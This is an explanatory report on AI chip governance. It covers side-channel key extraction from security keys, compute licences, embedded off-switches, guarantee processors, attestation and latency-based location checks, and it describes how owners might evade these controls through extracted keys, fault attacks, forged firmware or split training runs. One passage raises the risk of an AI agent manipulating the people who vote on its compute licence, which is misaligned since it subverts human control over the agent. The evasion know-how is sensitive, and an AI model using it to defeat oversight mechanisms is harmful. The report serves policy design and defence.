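The French company NinjaLab has published two side-channel attacks on security keys, small devices that people use as a second proof of identity when they log in. *A Side Journey To Titan* (2021) describes the first, on Google's Titan key, on sale since July 2018. NinjaLab measured the radio emissions of the key's NXP chip while it signed messages and recovered the signing key, which is enough to clone the device. Vumetric's *Researchers Show Google's Titan Security Keys Can Be Cloned* (2021) lists the requirements as several hours with the device, technical skill, custom software and relatively expensive equipment. According to SecurityWeek, Google acknowledged the research but paid no bounty because the flaw was in NXP's product. The attack also worked on keys that Google's supplier Feitian sold under its own name.

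The second attack, EUCLEAK, affected many more products. It concerns ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key, and everything else except k is public. The equation can't be solved while both d and k are unknown, but anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for d. To sign, the chip has to compute the inverse k⁻¹, and in Infineon's library the time this took depended slightly on k.

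Infineon's library masked k by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number before the inversion. But Roche showed that the timing was enough to work out the masked number, and the mask was too small to protect k, because a computer can search its roughly 4.3 billion possible values.

Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a security key made by Yubico. After exposing the chip, he needed only a few minutes of measurements. NinjaLab says the attack affects all Infineon security microcontrollers that run the library. It says these chips are also in electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars, but it had not checked whether the attack works on those products. A reader's comment under *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes NinjaLab's estimate that the flaw was more than 14 years old and had been through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN 5 for the other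 chips.

NVD's *CVE-2024-45678 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7 and older versions of the YubiHSM 2, which guards keys for servers. It also mentions other uses of the Infineon library. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) adds further product lines, including the YubiKey Bio Series and the Security Key Series. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after it leaves the factory, so a customer who wants the fix has to buy a new key. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a project to reproduce EUCLEAK that the security company NCC Group began at a client's request in late 2024, within months of the attack's publication.

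| Case | Access needed | Equipment | Time | What the attacker gets | In use before publication | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power analysis of smartcards, 1998–99 | The card | Ordinary laboratory instruments | Up to several hours | The card's keys | Years, for older designs | New cards, or systems that change keys often |
| Infineon SLE66, 2010 | The chip, plus spares to ruin | Microscope at $70,000, or $350 an hour | Six months for the first success | Code and data inside the chip | Several years | New chip designs |
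| DESFire MF3ICD40, 2011 | The card | A few thousand euros | Three to seven hours | All keys needed for a clone | Nine years | New cards |
| ROCA, 2017 | Only the public key | Rented computers, at most $76 or $40,300 per key, depending on its length | 45 minutes or 17 days at most | The private key | At least five years | Software updates and new keys |
| Google Titan, 2021 | The device | Relatively expensive, plus custom software | Several hours | The signing key, enough for a clone | Two and a half years | New devices |
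| EUCLEAK, 2024 | The device | Expensive, plus custom software | A few minutes of measurements, plus preparation and analysis | The signing key, enough for a clone | About 14 years | New devices, in the case of YubiKeys |

### One chip or every chip

All six are class breaks in the sense that every unit of the design had the flaw. They differ in how much work each additional unit takes. Tarnovsky's attack and those on DESFire, Titan and the YubiKey don't yield a master key, so they have to be repeated on each device. Tarnovsky's successors could skip most of his six months of work, but they would still have to open every chip whose secrets they wanted. With the other three attacks, the second device takes much less skill than the first.

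ROCA comes closest to a single break that compromises every chip, because an attacker can work remotely on any number of keys at once. But each key must still be broken separately. At an average of about $20,000 per 2,048-bit key, breaking all 750,000 Estonian cards would have cost about $15 billion. Breaking the card of a single minister or bank director would have cost about $20,000, which was reason enough to block all the cards.

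Whether the work per device protects anyone depends on the system. In offline payments it protects very little, because a single broken wallet can keep producing false money for as long as payees accept it. A limit on AI chips would be better off, since a defeated chip supplies only its own computing capacity, and an owner who wants the capacity of 10,000 chips may have to attack 10,000 of them. (This assumes that each chip has its own keys.)

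Attacking every chip individually may still be affordable. If each chip took seven hours, as with the slower DESFire attacks, 10,000 chips would take 70,000 hours, or about 35 technicians working for a year. At $200,000 per technician, that would cost $7 million. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the owner has already spent $300 million on them, so defeating the limits would add a little over 2 per cent. Seven hours is only a placeholder, since an AI chip is far larger and more complicated than a transit card, but a determined owner might still pay ten times as much. However, the price of the chips also helps the defender. Tarnovsky could ruin one cheap chip after another, whereas an attack that destroys one AI chip in five would cost this owner $60 million in hardware.

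### Why so little fraud has followed

Few of these attacks led to known mass fraud. NinjaLab advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because logins without one are easier to attack. That reasoning is sound for YubiKeys, because a criminal would have to steal the key, take it to a laboratory, open it, extract the secret and return it before the owner noticed, whereas a fake login page costs almost nothing.

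Most of these obstacles disappear if the owner is the attacker. Only skill and equipment remain, and an owner can buy or rent both.

Pay television is a closer parallel to AI chips. Anderson remarks that people use tamper resistance "precisely where there is mutual mistrust", which is what makes it difficult. Demand for forged pay-TV cards gave capable people a reason to attack the chips. The low level of fraud on bank cards and security keys may therefore be due as much to weak motives and checks elsewhere in the system as to the chips. Chips that take an expert, a laboratory and several hours to attack still greatly benefit a payment system with millions of ordinary users, because nearly all of them are unable to mount such an attack. AI chips have far fewer owners, and many of them could hire the expert.

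### AI-found weaknesses and algorithms fixed at the factory

Until recently, designers could treat the mathematics as the most dependable part of a chip. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented two attacks that researchers had found with the company's AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code.

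In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found flaws in the mathematics of some encryption and signature methods used online. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report reposted on LessWrong by interstice, writes that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

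A chip may be unable to replace a weak algorithm through a software update, as a website can, because it usually checks its own firmware with a public key and an algorithm that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in its advisory of 2 December that such firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". The agency advises owners to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted in the article, stresses that nobody has broken RSA and that the guidance mostly repeats earlier advice with a tighter schedule, but she is most concerned about devices "whose cryptography was set at the factory".

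For a chip that restricts its owner, a broken signature algorithm would be worse than any case in the table. Suppose an AI chip accepts every compute licence that carries the regulator's signature. If somebody learns to forge signatures under that algorithm, every chip of the design will accept forged licences, and the owner won't need a microscope or hours of measurement per chip. An update might not help, because the chip would check it with the same broken algorithm. The owner could forge an update, and she has reason to refuse the genuine one. Offline wallets have the same weakness, but a bank can send out new cards for about a pound each.

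AI may also make physical attacks easier. Certification laboratories score an attack partly by the expertise and time it requires, so a model that supplied expertise and saved time would lower the scores of attacks rated years ago. This is an inference, because the findings the companies have announced concern mathematics, not measurements of chips. The same models could help manufacturers find flaws like the one in Infineon's library before the chips go on sale.

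Moving to post-quantum algorithms removes only part of the risk. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. But in the same week, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto concludes from the NSA's advice that the ability to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength.

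When a chip's signature scheme can't be replaced, its designer can choose a more cautious one. Hash-based signatures depend on fewer mathematical assumptions than the alternatives, and the NSA's current suite of algorithms includes them for signing firmware. A chip can also require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger has to break both. The longer hash-based signatures and the second check would strain a 50-cent transit card but not a data-centre processor, so this is one of the few problems that are easier to solve on an AI chip than on a card.

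## Usage caps and licences for AI chips

An issuer loads money onto an offline wallet by sending it a signed message. A regulator could grant an AI chip permission to compute in much the same way. Most proposals combine this licence with a meter in the chip that counts how much of the permitted computation the owner has used.

### From signature to shutdown

Suppose a company owns a data centre full of chips that need licences. The details vary between proposals, but the process would go roughly like this:

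1. The company sends the identity numbers of its chips to a licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a short message for each chip with its private key. The message names the chip, sets a budget (a number of clock cycles, for example) and may include an expiry date. It also carries a licence number, so that the chip can recognise a licence it has already used.
3. The company passes the message to the chip. A technician could carry it in on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
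4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, confirms that the licence is new and meant for this chip, and adds the budget to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND Corporation version of licensing in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

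The authority turns a chip off by not renewing its licence. It never sends a "stop" command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. If each licence lasts a month, a chip can run for up to a month after the authority decides to turn it off, and longer if the owner has saved up licences.

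The meter resembles the balance in Ana's wallet. A signed message tops it up, the chip has to reject a message it has already accepted, and the scheme fails if the owner can restore an earlier state. But a wallet has to keep its balance when the battery runs out, because its user would otherwise lose money, whereas an authority can replace a lost computing allowance for free. Some designs therefore reset the meter to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the owner has no saved allowance to restore.

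The meter also has no equivalent of Ben's phone to back it up, so the chip's own check is the only one.

### Licensing by firmware update

The quickest design to introduce would need no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding the licence check to a chip's firmware, the built-in program that controls it at the lowest level. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

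To prevent reuse, each new licence must have a higher number than any the chip has accepted before. The chip has to store the highest number somewhere the owner can't change it. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough, even if the record is signed, because the owner could restore an earlier copy, as with a software wallet. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, which a chip can blow but never repair, as a monotonic counter. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. If 100 fuses have to last five years, at one per licence, each licence must cover at least 18 days, and a chip could keep running for that long after the authority stops issuing licences. Alternatively, the chip could produce a random number every time it starts and wait for the authority to sign it.

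Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so an owner could stockpile them. He suggests that before issuing more, the authority ask for a signed report from the chip (an attestation) that the owner has used the old ones. An expiry date would be simpler, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't turn back.

The main advantage is speed. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100, a widely used AI chip, already has the necessary security features. The update could also reach chips that customers have already bought, though they would have little reason to install it. Petrie proposes requiring installation as a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

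The licence check is only as strong as the protection of the firmware. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, an owner who hasn't installed a later one can keep using it indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that a well-timed voltage disturbance can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, which need not contain a licence check. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat his design but expects them to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours similar measures against smuggling, says they are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

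### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. A block with no allowance would stop working, making the chip's results useless.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner sends to the authority. It accepts only a licence signed for that number. An old licence won't match the new number, so the block doesn't need a permanent record of the licences it has used.

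Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks in every chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas finding one weak point is usually enough. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a billion dollars to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state openly attacking its own chips as a more ambitious case.

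The blocks in the main design only check signatures and hold no private key, so an attacker can't extract one through a side channel, as attackers did with the DESFire card, the Titan key and the YubiKey. Fault attacks remain possible, because a disturbance could make a block skip its check. Petrie's defence is to vary the timing between blocks, so that one disturbance can't hit all of them at the right moment.

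*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the protections that smartcard makers have learned to add, such as masking and glitch detectors. Blocks with no secret to hide have less need for masking, but glitch detectors would still take up space.

Having thousands of blocks doesn't help if someone finds a logical error they all share or learns to forge their signatures, because every block in every chip would then fail. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including some with post-quantum signatures and some that don't use cryptography. Each block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits, and the authority would have a copy. For each licence, the block would request 50 of those bits, chosen at random.

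If each chip has 1,000 blocks and each block needs two licences a day, the authority would have to sign two billion licences a day for a million chips, or about 23,000 a second. Software would have to approve nearly all of them.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal puts the control in a separate guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, and it shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the chip.

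Because the guarantee processor is programmable, it can enforce much more specific rules than a simple allowance. It could allow everyday work without a licence but require one for a large training run. To keep the rules current, it could block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also suggests a permanent minimum, a kind of bill of rights for owners, that would let a chip without a licence do small jobs or run approved models. But nobody could reliably force an owner to update that minimum, so a loophole in it might never be fixed.

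The processor's position affects its cost. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it directly in the path of the data, where an owner would find it harder to feed it false information. The processor would then have to encrypt the data passing through it. They estimate that on an H100, encrypting traffic to the rest of the server would take the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3 per cent for the fast links to other chips and about 11 per cent for all traffic to the chip's memory. One of the cheaper options is to replace the network card, which already handles data travelling between servers.

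A single processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets past it can bypass the whole scheme. Petrie is an author of all three designs, so they are successive attempts at the same problem and not independent evidence that it can be solved.

| | Firmware licence | Embedded security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Clock cycles on one chip | Operations in each block | Potentially, operations across many chips |
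| Protection against reuse | Record of the highest licence number | New random number for each licence | Expiry date and a secure clock |
| Main weakness | Relies on existing firmware security | A flaw shared by all blocks | One processor to defeat |
| Earliest chips | Some already sold | New designs only | New designs, or existing ones with added parts |
| Status | Paper design | Paper design | Paper design, with an early prototype that measures power use |

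### Prototypes, products and a failed mining limiter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of governing AI chips as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". "Requires R&D" means an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. On-chip metering, embedded off-switches, flexHEG and licences enforced in hardware all have this rating. The currently deployable methods are mostly administrative, such as inspections, export controls and cloud companies' billing records. The ratings are based on published work, so they could miss something a chip maker has built privately.

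An H100 already has some parts of a usage meter, since it checks its firmware at startup and has counters for the operations it performs. But engineers designed those counters to find faults, and the firmware can access them. According to the paper, this makes them the weakest basis for a meter that has to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

Chips with built-in guarantee processors would also take years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which looks out of reach because the design still lacked a full prototype in April 2026.

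Intel On Demand is one of two commercial products that come fairly close to a compute licence. Customers pay to activate features already present in a server processor, and the RAND researchers considered the product commercially viable. It shows that a manufacturer can control a chip's functions after selling it, but businesses have little reason to attack the lock because they can pay for the features they want.

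Nvidia's mining limiter faced much more hostile owners. In 2021 the company began slowing some of its gaming cards when they mined cryptocurrency, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model, and by mid-2022 mining software had got around it on most of the others. Petrie points out that a licence would be simpler to build because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing, which removes one weakness of the limiter. But once somebody had published working software, miners didn't need a laboratory or any skill of their own, and software exploiting a flaw in licensing firmware could spread in the same way.

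### Why a cap on each chip misses a large training run

Many proposals set their threshold by the total number of operations in a training run. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

On 10,000 chips, this takes about 290 days, and each chip performs 10²² operations. On 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days, and each chip performs only 10²¹. A small laboratory that keeps 100 chips busy all year uses more per chip than either:

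| Owner | Chips | Time | Operations per chip | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 100 | One year | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Large training run | 10,000 | 290 days | 10²² | 10²⁶ |
| The same run on more chips | 100,000 | 29 days | 10²¹ | 10²⁶ |

The number of operations on one chip shows how long it has been busy, but not how many other chips it was working with. A yearly cap low enough to interrupt the run on 100,000 chips would therefore stop the laboratory's chips before the end of January, although the laboratory does only about 1 per cent as much computing in total. It would also stop a chip that answers chatbot questions all year. A cap high enough for the laboratory would allow both versions of the large run.

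Petrie's firmware scheme aims only to switch off smuggled or unapproved chips, so this isn't a flaw in it. A regulator that wants to limit training runs needs more information. The total of the licences issued to a company wouldn't show whether it had trained one large model or a hundred small ones. A developer could also divide a training run between cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training run for BLOOM, an earlier language model, could have passed for 58 separate runs of 10²² operations.

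### Adding up operations across chips

The guarantee processor could in principle solve this problem, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. In the method Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and keeps a list of the counts it has received from others. Whenever the chip sends data, the list goes with it. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already on it, keeps the higher count. The sum of the counts is the most computing that could have contributed to the data.

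The processors have to keep a separate count for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the processors kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A list of counts shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

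An owner could try to evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the partly trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would delay the loading of large amounts of data unless an auditor confirmed where the data came from. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay at each restart, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The delay would also hold up honest developers whose new data had not been checked by an auditor.

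Someone could also train several smaller models separately and combine them later outside the system. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this would probably work less well than training one large model. The paper suggests setting limits somewhat lower to allow for it.

### The same capability from fewer operations

Even a perfect count of operations doesn't account for developers learning to do more with each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 290 days to train on 10,000 chips could be trained in the same time on about 1,700 chips a year later, and about 280 the year after.

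The EU's AI Act already has this difficulty. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an argument that this threshold is obsolete, because developers can now produce strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, with a fraction of the computing that earlier models needed. Adapting an existing model through further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, so a cap meant for large training runs would rarely restrict it.

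*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less computing. Licences suit this better than a limit built into the chip, because the authority can issue smaller budgets without changing the hardware. But a lower threshold covers more companies, and using more computing in training isn't the only way to make a model more capable. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Models can also perform better if they do more computing when they answer a question.

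Smaller runs are also easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Licensed chips in a small building would still have their meters, but chips without meters could go unnoticed there. At least several hundred thousand existing AI chips have no publicly known owner.

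Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. They treat licensing mainly as a way to reduce the inspectors' work. The last resort in their preferred regime is to cut the power to the whole building, which doesn't depend on any mechanism in the chips.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

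In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia denied the allegation. The company's chief security officer, David Reber, followed with a blog post in August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

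Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects secret backdoors and also any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely without the user's consent. It calls such controls a gift to hackers, a single point of failure and a threat to trust in American technology. Hospitals and air-traffic systems also use Nvidia's chips, so the damage could spread well beyond AI companies. Reber cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He distinguishes kill switches from a phone's remote-wipe function because the phone's owner controls it and can choose not to use it.

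Part of this argument does not apply to the licensing proposals. A compute licence is not secret, and the authority doesn't need access to the chip or its data. FlexHEG's designers want to publish the design so that outsiders can look for backdoors. A licensed chip also wouldn't need to accept commands from the internet, so a hacker would have no "off" command to send.

The argument about a single point of failure is stronger. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could unlock every chip. If the authority lost the key, or an attacker destroyed it, all the chips would stop once their licences ran out. Ordinary mistakes matter too. In London, a fault disabled at least 40,000 Oyster travel cards in one day. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends backup keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last long enough for people to repair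 a failed connection. Longer licences make accidental shutdowns less likely, but the off-switch then takes longer to work.

Nvidia could lose customers who fear that Washington can turn their chips off, though Petrie suggests that licensing might let it sell chips that export controls would otherwise block. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) quotes a former congressional staff member who considers Nvidia the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act. A trade group that includes Nvidia argues that this and related bills could undermine US competitiveness. On 3 December 2026, however, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip export bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

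The passage Rehman quotes from the House committee's text of the bill calls for a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Such verification doesn't require any power to switch the chip off.

### Sharing the signing key

The main reply to fears of abuse is to divide the authority. A chip could require signatures from k of n independent bodies, such as national regulators. Sharing makes it harder to steal enough keys to forge a licence. Whether it also makes it harder to shut the chips down depends on k, because a licence becomes impossible as soon as n − k + 1 of the bodies refuse to sign. With five governments, the choices look like this:

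| Signatures needed | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every government's signature would let any one of them shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no government can stop the chips alone, but any of them can keep its own chips running whatever the others decide. A majority rule is a compromise, but it may not reassure a country that expects to be in the minority.

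A chip can check three signatures almost as easily as one. The difficulties are mostly institutional, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and reports no known prototype. The main answer to the political objection is therefore less developed than the off-switch itself.

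*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people whom an AI agent affects decide whether it gets a compute licence. Supporters and opponents contribute units of a special voting currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units has a strength of only 36, although the supporters gave just 20 units in total. The supporters win if their lead exceeds a set margin, and a separate safety ceiling limits how much computing they can approve. The proposal excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The main unsolved problem, according to the paper, is that an agent might manipulate its voters. The scheme also assumes a chip that reliably enforces the licence.

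A share in the signing key might answer part of China's objection, since Beijing would have a say in whether its chips keep running. But China would also have to trust that the chips contain no other way to disable them, and the dispute over the H20 shows that this suspicion can arise on little evidence. A government that doesn't want to depend on foreign signatures can invest in making its own chips without a licence check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement this way.

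## Attestation and location checks for AI chips

In attestation, a chip sends an authority a signed report about its identity and software. Unlike a compute licence, which lets the authority stop a chip, attestation only provides information, and people decide how to act on it. If the authority also times the reply, it can calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. These checks are closer to widespread use than licences. Nvidia already supplies software for proving where its chips are, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include a bill on checking the location of exported chips in the annual defence act.

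### How a chip produces a signed report

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought 1,000 AI chips, and the US Commerce Department wants to know whether it still has them. The details vary between products, but attestation generally works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer sets a different private key in each chip. It records the matching public key with the chip's serial number and signs a certificate for it.
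2. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the silicon measures the firmware before running it. Measuring a program means calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The firmware then measures the next program in the same way before starting it.
3. The verifier, here the Commerce Department or somebody working for it, sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
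4. The chip signs a report that contains this number, its identity and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, looks up the chip in the manufacturer's records, and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

The random number stops the company from replaying an old report, as in Ana's payment to Ben.

The chip also has to keep altered firmware from replacing its own measurement with an approved one. In a common design, the chip keeps a running value R, which starts at zero. For each program with measurement m, it replaces R with the hash of R and m together:

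R(new) = H(R(old), m)

A program can add to R but can't choose the result, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular hash. By the time altered firmware starts running, its measurement is already part of R, and only a restart sets R back to zero. After a restart, the program in the silicon measures the firmware again before anything else can run.

Nothing measures that first program. If it contains a mistake that lets altered firmware run unmeasured, the chip will sign reports that list approved firmware while running something else. The manufacturer can't correct the mistake with an update, because the program is part of the silicon.

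### What a valid report can't prove

A valid report proves that something holding the chip's key answered after the verifier sent the challenge. If the key exists only inside the chip and the start-up program works properly, the report also proves which chip answered and which firmware it started with.

Attestation doesn't show what a chip is used for or who is using it. A chip can run the same firmware whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model for a weapons programme, so its reports would contain identical measurements in both cases. The Malaysian company could rent its 1,000 chips to a customer in Shenzhen who logs in over the internet, and every report would still be accurate. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rules address this problem through export licences. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the department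 wants to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

Designers could include more in the report, such as a guarantee processor's count of the operations used in a training run. But nobody can tell from that count whether a model will do harm, since a model that helps design vaccines may need as much computing as one that helps design toxins.

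The measurements also describe the software only as it was at start-up. If somebody later exploits a flaw in approved firmware, the next report will look the same. The verifier can stop accepting that firmware version once the flaw is known, but until then it will keep accepting the reports.

### When the owner gets the key out

An owner who extracts the chip's signing key, as researchers did with the Titan and YubiKey security keys, can use an ordinary computer to sign a report that the chip is running approved firmware. The verifier can't tell this report from a real one.

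Researchers with physical access have defeated attestation on commercial server hardware. Intel and AMD, whose processors work alongside AI chips in many servers, have responded to such research by saying that these physical attacks are outside their products' security model. That exclusion is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a server, for example, wants protection from the cloud company's software and from other tenants, and it relies on the company to keep attackers physically away from the hardware. A regulator checking exported chips can't rely on physical security in the same way, because the company it is checking controls access to the chips.

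If each chip has its own key, an owner who extracts one can impersonate only that chip. A verifier might notice two devices answering under the same identity, but the owner can avoid this by keeping the real chip from responding. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could do more damage by certifying keys for chips that never existed. A verifier with access to the manufacturer's records can reject serial numbers that the factory never produced.

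### Calculating the greatest possible distance

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the same exchange can reveal whether a chip has moved. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Satellite positioning wouldn't work as well because its signals are too weak inside data centres and are easy to fake.

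Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the landmark sent the challenge, the signal spent at most half of that time on the way out. The chip can therefore be at most

200 × t/2 = 100t km

away. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark.

The chip is usually much closer than 500 km. Suppose the equipment takes 2 of the 5 milliseconds to process the messages, and the cable route is one and a half times as long as the straight line. The signal then travels for 3 milliseconds and covers 300 km of cable in each direction, so the chip is 200 km away. The verifier should still assume the chip could be 500 km away, because an owner could hide a longer distance by buying faster equipment and laying a straighter cable.

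She could also use a faster medium. Radio signals in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, as does light in special hollow fibres, so a cautious verifier who suspects a government would use 150t instead:

| Fastest reply | Greatest distance in ordinary fibre | Greatest distance by radio or hollow fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

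The time limit for a chip's reply depends on how far the landmark is from places where the chip isn't allowed. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. But the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a chip in Nanning could reply to a landmark in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds. The verifier would need a stricter limit for that landmark, and data centres in permitted locations might fail it if their connections are slow.

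The chip's own calculations can make the measurement less accurate. If the chip takes 20 milliseconds to produce a signature, the upper limit on its distance from the landmark grows by 2,000 km, even if the two are close together. One remedy is for the chip and the landmark to use the signing key before the timing starts to agree on a temporary secret. The landmark then times only a short answer calculated from that secret.

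Busy networks cause random delays, so the landmark sends many challenges and uses only the fastest reply. If ten replies take between 5 and 12 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km, because a signal can't travel farther than that and back in 5 milliseconds.

### Why the owner can add delay but not remove it

The owner controls the server and network around the chip, so she can delay the chip's replies for as long as she wants. This makes the chip appear farther away than it is, which does not help her. To make it appear closer, she would have to send the signal faster than light or have an answer ready before the challenge arrives.

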